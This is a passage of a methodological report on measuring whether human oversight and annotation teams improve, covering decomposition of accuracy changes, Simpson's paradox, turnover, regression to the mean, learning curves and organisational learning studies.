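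The methods can give very different results on real data. New Slovenian firms were less productive than surviving ones in every year that Melitz and Polanec examined. By their method, entry contributed −2.3 points to labour productivity growth over five years, but the contribution was +4.1 by the Griliches–Regev method and +9.9 by the method of Foster and colleagues. Over the first year alone, all three methods gave between −2.2 and −2.9. The results differ less over short intervals because the survivors have had less time to move away from any fixed reference.

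The older answer is sometimes more useful, however. Suppose the stayers rose from 70% to 80% through practice, with no new guideline, and the laboratory deliberately hired people who could already score 80%. Melitz and Polanec's formula still gives the joiners a contribution of zero. But if the laboratory had hired at its old standard of 70%, the average would have reached only 76%, so 4 of the 10 points depended on hiring. The two cases have identical scores but differ in how well the joiners would have done otherwise, which no formula can work out from the scores.

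For an oversight team, comparing people on the same date is still the better default, because any effect of new tools or easier items that is the same for everyone cancels out. That effect is counted entirely in the stayers' part of the change, so that part can't be attributed to learning alone.

Another split, older than any of these, doesn't follow individuals at all. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published it in 1955 to explain why two populations have different death rates or similar rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023) set out her formula in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*. For a team divided into categories such as specialists and generalists, it is:

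- effect of the changed mix = sum over categories of (average of old and new accuracy) × (change in share)
- effect of changed accuracy = sum over categories of (average of old and new share) × (change in accuracy)

Kitagawa's formula needs only the share and accuracy of each category, so a contractor could supply the figures without disclosing anyone's individual record. But it can't treat joiners or leavers as categories, because each category needs a score on both dates, and joiners have no earlier score and leavers have no later one. An improvement that comes from hiring can also look like learning, because the specialists on the later date may be different people from those on the earlier one.

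Kitagawa used averages to treat the two populations symmetrically instead of making one of them the standard, as *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) explains. The choice of standard matters when the mix and the accuracies both change. Suppose a laboratory raises the specialists' share of the work from 20% to 60%, while their accuracy improves from 75% to 90% and the generalists' accuracy stays at 80%. The average accuracy rises from 79% to 86%.

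| Split | Changed mix | Changed accuracy | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value the new mix at old accuracies | −2 | +9 | – |
| Value the new mix at new accuracies | +4 | +3 | – |
| Kitagawa's averages | +1 | +6 | – |
| Three parts | −2 | +3 | +6 |

Using more specialists looks like a mistake at the old accuracies, when they were worse than the generalists, and like a good decision at the new ones. The last row has a separate interaction term for the gain that occurred only because specialists both improved and handled more work. Kitagawa's averages split this term equally between the two changes.

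In *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, Naszodi (2021) found a real case of such a reversal. She studied why the share of couples with equal education changed in five countries, separating the effect of people's preferences from that of the supply of partners at each education level. For Romania between 1977 and 1992, the estimated effect of changing preferences was negative when she kept the interaction separate and positive when she added it to preferences. In the American and Portuguese data, the choice hardly mattered. Naszodi favours the three-part version, which keeps the interaction separate. She compares the interaction to the pleasure of drinking instant coffee, which makes little sense to credit to the powder or the water alone because it needs both.

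Papers split the change in different ways. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses three parts for its main results and Kitagawa's averages as a check. *Group-Level Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) removes the asymmetry by using the combined population as the reference. A laboratory can calculate all four rows of the table in minutes. If the sign of a part depends on the row, as it does here for the changed mix, the laboratory can conclude only that the two changes worked together.

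### When the average falls but every cohort rises

A team's average can move in the opposite direction from the average of every group within it, which is known as Simpson's paradox. Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2015) found a clear example in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, a study of 1.17 billion Reddit comments. The average comment was about 16% shorter in 2013 than in 2009, but over the same years the average rose by 10% among users who had first posted in 2008 and by 6% among those who had first posted in 2009. In general, each yearly cohort's comments became shorter soon after its members joined and then steadily longer.

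Newcomers brought down the overall average comment length. People who joined in 2013 wrote comments about 18% shorter in their first year than the 2009 cohort had in theirs, and each cohort was much larger than the last. Barbosa and colleagues do not know why later users wrote shorter comments, but suggest that newcomers may have imitated the comments they saw on arrival, or that Reddit's voting system may have rewarded people for writing many short comments.

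Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018) show in *Can you Trust the Trend?* that a trend can reverse in this way only if the mix of groups changes along with the variable on the horizontal axis and the groups differ in their scores. An oversight team that hires in waves meets the first condition when the variable is the date and the groups are cohorts. It meets the second if, for example, experienced reviewers are more accurate than beginners.

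Changes in who is being measured can also distort trends within a single work session. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) describes a study of Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where the asker can mark one answer as the best. Overall, answers written later in a sitting were more likely to be marked best. But among sittings with the same number of answers, the chance fell with each successive answer. The overall trend rose because people who wrote many answers in a sitting tended to write better ones, and only they wrote the later answers. Similarly, if a laboratory's best reviewers work the longest shifts, average accuracy could appear to rise with hours worked even if everyone is getting tired.

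### Selective departure and late recruits

Even when we separate cohorts, a cohort's average can change because the people who leave differ from those who stay. Barbosa and colleagues found that the average posting rate in Reddit cohorts rose over time because less active users left, not because the remaining users grew more committed. They divided each cohort by how long its members eventually stayed. The longest-staying users had started out more active, and their posting rate stayed level or declined slightly.

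The same process can look like learning in an oversight team. Suppose a cohort of twenty reviewers contains ten who always score 90% and ten who always score 70%, for an average of 80%. If five of the weaker reviewers leave by June, the average rises to 83.3%, and if the other five leave by December, it reaches 90%. A chart of average accuracy against tenure would show a gain of ten points, though nobody learned anything. Looking up the first-month scores of the ten who remained would reveal this, because they were already scoring 90%.

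Departures can make a group's average look worse as well as better. On Reddit, users who wrote longer comments tended to leave sooner, which should have reduced each cohort's average comment length. The average rose anyway, among both short-lived and long-lived users, so it understated how much users' behaviour had changed.

Lerman proposes testing for such effects by shuffling the data to destroy the individual pattern and checking whether the overall trend remains. For a team, one could shuffle each reviewer's scores among the months that person worked, which removes any improvement over time within a person's record. If the team's average still rises, changing membership is a likely reason. But the work may also have become easier during the year, in which case people who joined late would have higher scores throughout, and part of the trend would remain after the shuffle.

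Following only the stayers avoids the illusion in the cohort of twenty, but it can overstate learning if the people who leave are those who would have got worse. Suppose ten reviewers all score 80%, and over the next six months five would rise to 84% and five would fall to 76%, perhaps from boredom. If the second five quit before the next test, the stayers' part of the split is +4 and the leavers' part is zero, because the leavers had scored the same as everyone else when last tested. The formula therefore gives a four-point gain from learning, even though six more months would not have changed the average of the original ten. Statistical corrections for departures can help only if the laboratory recorded things that predict who leaves.

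Later recruits can also differ from earlier ones. In *What's Mine becomes Yours*, Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024) trained crowdworkers to spot when a news interviewer was paraphrasing a guest. Of the 347 people who started the training, 95 gave up and 126 failed a comprehension or attention check. For one set of 100 exchanges, the researchers recruited people on six days in June 2023. Those recruited later passed fewer checks and needed more time. The researchers could not explain this, and from then on they recruited everyone at once.

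The keenest or most capable workers may respond to an advertisement first, so a laboratory that keeps hiring from the same pool would get weaker candidates over time. A fixed entrance test limits this effect. Wegmann and colleagues think the effect on their published labels was minimal because they discarded the work of anyone who failed. As candidates get weaker, though, the laboratory has to test more people for each one it accepts. If it lowers the pass mark to fill its places, the joiners' contribution to the change in the average will fall, even if the training is as good as before.

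### Regression to the mean after dismissals

Laboratories often dismiss their lowest scorers, which immediately raises the team's average. Part of that rise usually disappears on the next test. A low score reflects both low skill and bad luck, such as an unusually hard set of items. Dismissing the lowest scorers removes people who had bad luck and keeps people who had good luck, but that good luck does not carry over to the next test.

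In the extreme case, reviewers' scores differ only by luck. Suppose every reviewer has a true accuracy of 80% and takes a test of 50 items. Their scores will have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or about 5.7 points. The lowest quarter will average about 73% and the rest about 82.4%. If the laboratory dismisses the lowest quarter, its recorded average rises by about 2.4 points, even though all the reviewers were equally accurate. On a retest with new items, the remaining reviewers will average 80% again.

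In most teams, reviewers do differ in accuracy, so some of the gain is real. If true accuracy also varies with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, dismissing the lowest-scoring quarter raises the recorded average by about 3.4 points, and about half of that gain will remain on a retest. Lengthening the test to 200 items reduces the illusory gain in the team of identical reviewers from 2.4 points to 1.2.

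This effect can distort the split between stayers and leavers. In the team of identical reviewers, suppose the laboratory uses the same test to choose whom to dismiss and to calculate the earlier scores. The leavers' part is then 0.25 × (82.4 − 72.8) = +2.4, and the stayers' part is 80 − 82.4 = −2.4. A manager might wrongly conclude both that the dismissals worked and that they damaged the morale of those who stayed.

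Training for weak reviewers can look effective for the same reason. If the laboratory sends the lowest quarter on a course instead of dismissing them, their average will rise from about 73% to 80% on the next test, even if the course is useless. To find out whether the course helped, the laboratory would have to compare them with equally low scorers who did not take it.

The remedy is to use separate items for choosing people and for measuring them. A laboratory can divide each reviewer's gold items at random into two halves, use one half to decide on dismissals, and use the other for the earlier scores in the split. Luck in the second half is then no more likely to favour those who stay than those who go. If the laboratory hired the applicants with the highest entrance scores, those scores reflect more good luck than bad, so it should measure joiners' accuracy on gold items they judged after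 they started work.

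## Do individual reviewers get better with practice?

The part of a change in a team's average that comes from reviewers who stayed mixes learning with the effects of new tools, new guidelines and shifts in the work. To isolate the learning, an analyst has to know how reviewers usually improve with practice and how to separate that improvement from everything else that changes over time.

### Learning curves

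People who practise a task usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Psychologists have mostly described this with two formulas, which Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) compare in *Refining the Law of Practice*. They give a person's average response time after N practice trials:

- power law: time = α + β × N^(−r)
- exponential law: time = α + β × e^(−rN)

Here α is the time the person approaches with unlimited practice, β is the extra time they need at the start, and r is how fast they learn. The same laws can describe a reviewer's error rate instead of time. Under the exponential law, each trial removes the same fraction of the remaining excess over α, whereas under the power law that fraction shrinks with each trial, so it is only a tenth as large on the hundredth trial as on the tenth.

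In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted each person's results separately in 17 data sets and found that the exponential law fitted most people better than the power law. Earlier evidence had long favoured the power law, which fitted the averaged results better in all 15 experiments that Newell and Rosenbloom analysed in 1981. But averaging exponential curves produces something close to a power curve whenever people learn at different rates, as Evans and colleagues explain.

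Suppose Ana and Ben both start with an error rate of 30% and would eventually reach 10%. With each batch of items, the gap between Ana's error rate and 10% shrinks by half, while Ben's shrinks by a tenth.

| Batches completed | Ana's error rate | Ben's error rate | Average | Fraction of the average excess that the next batch removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 28.0% | 24.0% | 24% |
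| 2 | 15.0% | 26.2% | 20.6% | 19% |
| 5 | 10.6% | 21.8% | 16.2% | 12% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 17.0% | 13.5% | 10% |

The last column falls because most of the early improvement comes from Ana and nearly all of the later improvement comes from Ben. An analyst who saw only the average would conclude that reviewers learn a smaller share of what they still have to learn with each batch, which is true of neither Ana nor Ben. The analyst would also infer that the typical reviewer has a few points left to gain after ten batches, when Ana has none and Ben has seven.

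Neither formula allows for a slow start. Evans and colleagues therefore add a delay, τ, to the exponential law:

time = α + β × (τ + 1) ÷ (τ + e^(rN))

With τ at zero, this is the ordinary exponential law. With a large τ, people improve slowly, then fast, then slowly again, as they might if they first worked through a rule step by step and later remembered the answers. This version did best in a clear majority of the task types Evans and colleagues examined, after they allowed for its greater flexibility. For a reviewer who starts 20 points above their eventual error rate, with τ = 19 and r = 0.5 per batch, the gap is still 18.4 points after two batches but only 2.4 after ten. A laboratory that evaluated its training after two batches would probably conclude that the training had failed.

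Individual learning curves can also have kinks. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) examined 25,280 curves of 500 measurements each, from four cognitive tasks. Several power curves joined end to end fitted them better than a single one. At the joins, performance typically dipped briefly and then rose above its earlier level, as one would expect if people were switching to a better strategy. A reviewer whose score drops for a week may therefore be about to improve.

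Most of this research timed people on tasks with clear right answers, such as mental arithmetic or searching for a symbol. Its learning curves may fit a reviewer's speed better than their ability to notice a misleading answer.

### Why tenure and date are hard to separate

Suppose an analyst has monthly scores for many reviewers and describes each score like this:

score = personal level + L × months of tenure + T × calendar month + noise

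L is what a month of practice adds. T is what a month on the calendar adds for everyone, for example because the work gets steadily easier. But tenure is just the calendar month minus the month in which the person started, so the same formula can be written as:

score = (personal level − L × starting month) + (L + T) × calendar month + noise

A person's starting month never changes, so the analyst can't distinguish its effect from their personal level. The analyst can therefore estimate the sum of L (the effect of practice) and T (the effect of changes in the work over time), but not each one separately. If everyone gains a point a month, practice may be adding one point while the work stays equally hard, two points while the work gets harder by one, or nothing while the work gets easier by one.

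Adding reviewers who start on other dates doesn't separate the effect of practice from changes in the difficulty of the work. Suppose Ben starts in January at 70% accuracy, Chloe starts in March at 70%, and both gain a point a month. They may be equally able, with practice adding a point a month. It is also possible that practice adds nothing, the work gets easier by a point a month, and Chloe is two points weaker than Ben, who scored 72% in March. Each new reviewer's underlying ability is also unknown, so both explanations will fit however many reviewers are added.

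The records can show whether learning slows down. If recruits gain three points in their first month and one point in every later month, whenever they started, the first month of practice must add two points more than a later one. A change in the work can't explain the difference, because it would have affected veterans too. But it could explain the one point gained in each later month, so a later month of practice could add one point or nothing.

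### Assumptions that separate them

One way to separate the effect of practice from other changes over time is to compare reviewers who judge different numbers of items over the same months. Suppose Ben judges 100 items a month and gains 1.5 points a month, while Chloe judges 300 and gains 2.5. If they learn equally from each item, Chloe's 200 extra items account for her extra point, so practice adds half a point per 100 items and other changes over time add one point a month. This works only if reviewers' workloads are unrelated to how fast they learn. If Chloe's manager gives her more items because she is improving, the method will overstate the effect of practice. It also needs large differences in workload, which are common on crowdsourcing platforms but less so among salaried staff.

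The other remedies all appear in research on teachers, where economists have tried to measure how much a teacher's effect on pupils' test scores grows with experience. Rockoff (2004), in *The Impact of Individual Teachers on Student Achievement*, assumed that teachers stop improving after about ten years, so any later change in their results must be due to calendar time rather than experience. Harris and Sass (2011), in *Teacher Training, Teacher Quality and Student Achievement*, grouped years of experience into bands, which amounts to assuming that nobody improves within a band. A third approach uses teachers who take a break from teaching, because calendar time passes without adding to their experience.

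Papay and Kraft (2015), in *Productivity Returns to Experience in the Teacher Labor Market*, showed that each of these assumptions can bias the result, and proposed another method. They first estimate the effect of each calendar year by comparing teachers with the same experience in different years, then subtract that effect from each teacher's own record. This method assumes that every new cohort starts out equally effective.

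Suppose that over a year, new reviewers on an oversight team gain four points from learning and veterans gain one, while the work and the guidelines stay the same. Suppose also that this year's recruits started one point higher than last year's, and that reviewers returning from a year's leave have lost one point through forgetting.

| Assumption | What the analyst attributes to the calendar | Estimated calendar effect | Estimated learning by new reviewers |
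|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans have stopped learning | Veterans' gain of one point | +1 | 3 |
| A break leaves skill unchanged | Returning reviewers' loss of one point | −1 | 5 |
| Every cohort starts equally good | Recruits' lead of one point over last year's | +1 | 3 |
| True values | – | 0 | 4 |

The errors can also go the other way. If veterans are getting bored and careless, assuming that they have levelled off overstates how much beginners learn. If reviewers do similar work for another company while on leave, using their performance when they return to estimate the calendar effect understates how much beginners learn.

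Comparing people of different tenure on the same date is simpler, but it also assumes the cohorts are alike. In the example, last year's recruits have gained four points, but this year's began one point higher, so the gap between them is only three. Departures can also distort the gap if weaker or stronger reviewers are more likely to leave.

Papay and Kraft found that teachers improve fastest in their first few years but continue to improve later in their careers. A method that assumes a plateau cannot detect the later growth and also understates the early growth. A laboratory that wants to estimate learning from existing records should try several of these assumptions. Similar estimates are more believable, but they can still be wrong, as they are in the first and third rows of the table. Randomising start dates would remove the need to assume that cohorts are alike.

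### Stable accuracy in simple work

The largest study of individual annotators, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found almost no change in accuracy. It analysed about nine million picture labels produced by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, over periods of three to nine months. It focused on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, each containing several descriptions, questions or checks.

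| Work | People | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of a picture | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about a picture | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other people's questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The individual workers' accuracy changed by about three points on average, but the rises and falls nearly cancelled out.

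People whose descriptions were already 97.9% accurate had little room to improve. The question writers seemed to have more, but Hata and colleagues attribute part of their error rate to questions that often have no clear answer, such as why a man in a picture looks angry.

Hata and colleagues had no gold labels for most of the work, so they scored it against the majority vote of other workers. This could have hidden an improvement shared by the whole crowd, because the standard would have risen too. But when the researchers checked 1,000 items themselves, they agreed with the majority on 98.2%. New voters who judged 15,000 items six months later reached the same decision on 99.3%. The majority vote was a steady standard for these simple factual questions, though it might not be for judging subtle faults in a chatbot's answer.

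Hata and colleagues noticed that many workers improved over their first few tasks and then levelled off. They used question writers' first 200 tasks to predict each writer's accuracy in the last tenth of their work. Fitting an S-shaped curve to those tasks gave an average error of 1.4 points, while averaging them gave an error of 3.0 points. Averaging only the first five tasks gave an error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 for guessing that everyone would end up at the overall average. For simple work, then, a laboratory would learn more about a reviewer's future accuracy from an early test than from months of waiting for them to improve.

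In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) asked 307 people to decide whether the entrances in 100 photographs were accessible to wheelchair users. A researcher had settled the correct answers beforehand. Everyone saw the same photographs in a different random order, so later ones were no easier on average than earlier ones. Accuracy tended to rise as people worked through the set, which took them less than five minutes on average.

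People probably became better at telling accessible entrances from inaccessible ones, though they may also have become readier to answer "accessible", since most of the gain came from accessible entrances. They already gave that answer too readily. They recognised between 86% and 95% of the accessible entrances, depending on their instructions and pay, but their accuracy on the others averaged between 60% and 76%, depending on the instructions. In the bell-curve model behind d′, answering "accessible" even more readily would have lost them more correct answers than it gained, yet their overall accuracy rose. The experiment had a single short session and no later test, so it is unclear whether they gained lasting skill or only warmed up.

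In the same experiment, people with precise rules scored 85.6%, while those with only a general description of accessibility scored 74.9%. Part of this gap was inevitable, because Laux and colleagues used the precise rules to decide which answers were correct. Still, if a laboratory introduced such rules halfway through the year, a reviewer's score could rise by about ten points without any practice.

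### Gains in speed and losses in variety

Among the workers Hata and colleagues followed, the time to check one question and answer fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4, while accuracy held steady. If a laboratory counts equally good work in less time as improvement, these workers improved. This is the study's clearest effect of practice, although without a comparison group, changes in the interface or the pictures could also explain it.

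Reviewers can also get faster because their tools improve. In *Correction as Annotation*, the annotator of medieval Latin corrected the output of a grammar-labelling program that the project retrained after each round. Between the first round and the ninth, the time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes to 0.50, and the share of words needing correction fell from 54% to between 14% and 18%. In the first three rounds, the time per corrected word rose from about 29 to 42 seconds, so the early speed-up can't simply be credited to faster corrections.

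Work can also become less useful while staying accurate. Hata and colleagues measured the share of two-word sequences in a person's picture descriptions that were unique, and it fell from 82.4% to 78.4% between the start and end of the person's work. About 7% of the writers had settled on stock phrases that fit almost any picture, which didn't lower their accuracy because the phrases were true. An oversight team has the same problem if a reviewer learns to write critiques that are always correct but never specific.

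### Relabelling the same items

Having people relabel the same items keeps the difficulty constant. Markiewicz and colleagues had annotators label social influence in 30 dialogues, then relabel them after a main task of about 175 others. The annotators' overall agreement with one another barely changed. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the psychologists and communication experts, and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among the teachers, parents and adolescents.

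The experts also wrote more the second time, listing 3.27 possible consequences of the influence per dialogue, up from 2.28. The non-experts went from 2.45 to 2.51. Markiewicz and colleagues take this as a sign of growing competence, since the later answers were also broader and more detailed. But the longer lists could equally contain more mistakes, which nobody can count without gold labels.

The same uncertainty affects the changes in the labels. Annotators applied the label "liking" 25% less often in the second round and "labelling" 46% more often. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the annotators had moved from a broad, intuitive category to a more exact one, but the annotators may instead have developed a new habit. Their average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, which would happen in either case. However, in a separate workload questionnaire, they rated their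 own performance lower after the second round than after the first.

As a more direct test of quality, Markiewicz and colleagues gave a language model examples from one round or the other and asked it to label the dialogues from the main task. With 30 examples, the overlap between its labels and the annotators' was 0.536 using second-round examples and 0.521 using first-round examples. However, the same annotators had labeled the main task after a calibration session that followed the first round. The second-round examples may have worked better because they shared the main task's labeling conventions, whether or not those conventions were correct.

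Any improvement could also have come from the calibration session, so it can't be credited to practice alone. A comparison group could have attended the same session and relabelled the 30 dialogues without doing the main task in between. The difference between the groups would then have measured the effect of labelling the other 175 dialogues.

Hidden repeats can reveal changes that have nothing to do with practice. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examines a rhetorical device in research papers, and two annotators marked the examples they found annoying. When 80 items came up again without warning, one annotator gave the same label to 61 and the other to 67. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for items from 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. Within each batch the rate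 was flat. A learning curve drawn through both batches would suggest a gradual change, but the annotator had shifted between sessions. One possible cause is that the annotator knew the results from the first batch, which the researchers had analysed before anyone labelled the second.

### When the same people agree less

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students, all native speakers of Setswana, who labelled the sentiment of seven batches of 500 tweets over about ten weeks. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, measured with a form of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. The same three people labelled every batch, so turnover can't be the cause.

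The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three annotators labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The average gap grew from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh. Abdulmumin and colleagues link this to the university calendar, because the fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines and the seventh with preparation for the end of the semester.

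However, long gaps and late batches occurred together, so the overall comparison can't separate the effect of the gap from the effects of fatigue, fading memory of the training or a change in the tweets. The students may also have been sitting together and talking, which could explain the near-perfect agreement within a minute. The labelling tool hid their answers from one another but couldn't stop them from talking. If they did confer early on, part of the decline reflects the loss of that contact rather than worse judgement.

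Abdulmumin and colleagues also looked for signs that annotators had stopped thinking about each tweet. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the three students. This is weak evidence of inattention. Runs would average about 1.6 if the finished dataset's labels were in random order, and a batch with more neutral tweets would produce longer runs even from an attentive annotator.

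Haste does not explain the drop in agreement well either. The students' typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but most of that speed-up came before agreement dropped. Neither the length of a tweet nor the certainty that it was in Setswana made much difference to agreement.

The study had no gold labels and used different tweets in every batch, so it can't establish that anyone became less accurate. Tweets on the border between negative and neutral caused most of the disagreements throughout, and one student may have learned to apply that distinction correctly while the others did not. If so, agreement would have fallen as that student improved. The timing makes a general loss of attention more likely. Repeating a fixed set of tweets with settled labels in every batch would have been a much better test.

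Fatigue may also explain why these students did worse over time while the crowdworkers stayed level. Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk can stop when they are tired or bored, and most stopped long before the end. The three students had to finish every batch, including during their exams. An employed oversight team is more like the students in this respect.

### Room to improve and feedback

Beginners have the most room to improve. In *Rethinking Annotation*, Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022) had 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian label texts in those languages over six days. Before and after each session, the learners answered ten questions about words in the texts and five from standard language tests. Within a session, those with only basic knowledge raised their vocabulary score from 7.3 to 8.4 out of 10, while advanced learners went from 9.3 to 9.4. Scores on the standard questions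 did not change significantly within a session. From the first session to the last, pre-session scores rose by about four percentage points on the standard questions and seven on vocabulary.

The gains within a session partly reflect memory, because the learners answered the same 15 questions twice and saw the words in between. The gains over six days could come from studying outside the experiment, since no comparison group took the tests without labelling anything. Yoo and colleagues had correct labels for the texts, and found that learners got about 7.5 items in 10 right, compared with 8.5 for native speakers. But they do not report what a laboratory would most want to know, whether the learners' labels became more accurate from day to day.

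People also need to find out when they are wrong. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, workers drew boxes around faces in photographs, and the quality of their work rose when gold questions told them how accurate they had been. Paying per face, paying bonuses, splitting up the task and having workers improve one another's boxes did not raise quality.

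The best version of these questions made the boxes 7.5% more accurate than no feedback and 5.7% more accurate than the basic version, so the basic feedback improved accuracy by only about 2%. The rest of the gain came from a design that also adjusted how often it tested people and attached warnings and bonuses to the results, so some of the improvement may reflect more effort rather than more skill.

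Showing reviewers their score may not be enough to improve their accuracy. Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 workers to need either 96% or 70% accuracy to be paid, and showed some of them their current rating. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant differences. The stricter standard mainly affected who stayed. Of the 267 people who faced the 96% threshold and could see their rating, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. The questions used for the rating were deliberately obvious, so mistakes on them were probably lapses of attention, which practice would do little to prevent.

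Oversight work often provides even less feedback. A reviewer who approves an answer containing a subtle error usually never finds out, and may become faster and more confident while missing the same error every time. Showing reviewers the correct answers to some gold items afterwards could prevent this, but the laboratory would then have to measure their progress on other gold items.

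## Can a team keep improving while its members leave?

When an experienced reviewer leaves, the team loses whatever only that person knew. How much it loses depends on where the team keeps its knowledge. A reviewer who has learned to recognise invented citations takes that skill with them. Team members also learn about each other. In a red team, for example, they know which colleague understands malware and whose hunches are usually right. Psychologists call this shared sense of who knows what a transactive memory system, and a newcomer has no part in it at first. Improvements held in guidelines, training courses, routines and equipment are organisational learning, and they remain even if everybody leaves.

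### Experience that fades

Studies of factories usually relate quality to everything the organisation has produced so far, whoever produced it:

defects per unit = A × K^β

K is the organisation's experience, measured as the number of units it has produced. A sets the overall level of defects, and β is a negative number that determines how fast they fall. With β = −0.3, defects halve each time experience grows tenfold. The formula has the same shape as the power law for individuals, but K keeps growing even when the workers change.

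A second version allows experience to fade:

K(t) = λ × K(t−1) + q(t−1)

K(t) is the stock of experience at the start of period t, q(t−1) is the amount produced in the previous period, and λ is the fraction of the older stock that carries over from one period to the next. If λ is 1, no experience is lost.

Suppose a new team reviews 1,000 items a month and gets 20% of them wrong once it has 1,000 items of experience. Its β is −0.3, and a tenth of its experience fades each month, so λ is 0.9. Its stock of experience is 1,900 at the start of the third month and 0.9 × 1,900 + 1,000 = 2,710 at the start of the fourth.

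| Start of month | Experience if nothing fades | Error rate | Experience if λ = 0.9 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 20.0% | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 16.2% | 1,900 | 16.5% |
| 4 | 3,000 | 14.4% | 2,710 | 14.8% |
| Long run | keeps growing | keeps falling | 10,000 | 10.0% |

Forgetting makes little difference at first. But the stock stops growing at 10,000, because the team then loses as much experience each month as it gains, 1,000 items' worth. If higher turnover lowered λ to 0.8, the stock would level off at 5,000 and the error rate at 12.3%. A team can therefore keep improving for months while people leave, and the only visible effect of the departures may be that improvement stops sooner. If a team's stock has reached 10,000 and its workload then halves, its error rate will also drift towards 12.3%, even if nobody leaves.

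Experience may fade because people have left or because those who stayed are out of practice, and λ doesn't distinguish between the two causes. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, developed a way to separate them and applied it to ambulance companies. They found that skill decay was one source of the forgetting, so a laboratory shouldn't attribute all of it to turnover.

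### A car plant that added a second shift

The most detailed evidence that a workplace can keep its knowledge when its workers change comes from a car factory. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed nearly 200,000 cars through one year of production. The manufacturer had just redesigned the car, rearranged the assembly line and organised the workers into teams. The factory's software recorded problems at hundreds of points on the line.

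Defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in eight weeks, a drop of roughly 70%, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as more than 80%. By the end of the year there were about 10 per car. Inspectors also examined 15 to 20 randomly chosen finished cars a day, and the cars' fault scores fell by about 70% in the first eight to ten weeks, which suggests that workers hadn't simply stopped recording problems. The most serious faults declined fastest.

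The weekly figures fit the first formula well, with β at about −0.28. Levitt and colleagues then allowed for forgetting and estimated that the plant kept 96.5% of its experience from week to week, but the margin of error included no forgetting. The daily figures showed clearer signs of forgetting and implied a loss of about 7% a week. At these rates, a plant that stopped production would have between 3% and 20% of its experience left after 45 weeks.

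Seven weeks after production began, the plant added a second shift of new workers, whose training consisted of watching the first shift at their stations for a week. The second shift had fewer defects than the first almost from the outset, and about 5–10% fewer on average over the year. If the first shift's workers had carried the improvement in their heads, the second shift should have started with something like 70 defects per car.

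Levitt and colleagues suggest that the plant moved resources from the first shift to the second, which may explain part of the newcomers' early lead. While the second shift was starting up, the first shift's defects ran about 15% higher than its learning curve predicted, though this was statistically significant only in the daily data. Even so, the second shift's defect rates stayed far below those the first shift had started with.

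The two shifts also had trouble at the same stations. In a given week, nearly two thirds of the stations in the worst fifth on the first shift were also in the worst fifth on the second, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Because the shifts were staffed by different people, this points to the equipment, the way the plant managed those stations, or bad batches of parts.

Absences had a small effect. Doubling the number of absent workers in a department was associated with about 11% more defects. Levitt and colleagues calculated that keeping absences all year as low as in the plant's better-attended periods would have reduced defects by only about 1%. This is a mild test of permanent departures, because an absent worker soon returns and the rest of the team at this plant already rotated through the same tasks.

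Experienced workers did have to learn again when the plant introduced new versions of the car. The second model arrived 17 weeks into production, when defects on the first had fallen by 85%. It started with far more defects than the first model then had, and took four weeks to match it. The third model arrived 13 weeks later and never caught up that year, averaging about 16 defects per car in the last 12 weeks while the other two averaged about 8. Defects on the first model also rose by nearly 30% while the third was starting up. An oversight team that begins checking a new kind of output may also do worse on its familiar work for a while, and a manager who lost several reviewers in the same month could easily blame the decline on their departure.

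Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of the knowledge was in the plant's equipment and organisation. Each team wrote its problems on a whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers fixed those they could at reasonable cost. Once they had moved a badly placed tool, the improvement remained even if the worker who noticed the problem left. In the journal version, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) add that workers were important in passing on what the plant learned, even though they did not retain most of it. If workers had left before noticing any problems, managers would have had few to fix.

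The first shift might have taught the second everything it knew in that one week of watching. Levitt and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the knowledge had taken months to build and because teaching would explain why the second shift matched the first, but not why it did better. The second shift's workers may also have been more capable or more experienced from the start, which would explain their better results.

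Knowledge doesn't always pass so completely from one shift to another. In *Organizational Learning Curves*, Epple, Argote and Devadas (1991) studied another plant that added a second shift several months into production. They reasoned that if all the knowledge were in the technology, the new shift should receive all of it, since both shifts used the same machines. They found that much of the knowledge carried over, but not all.

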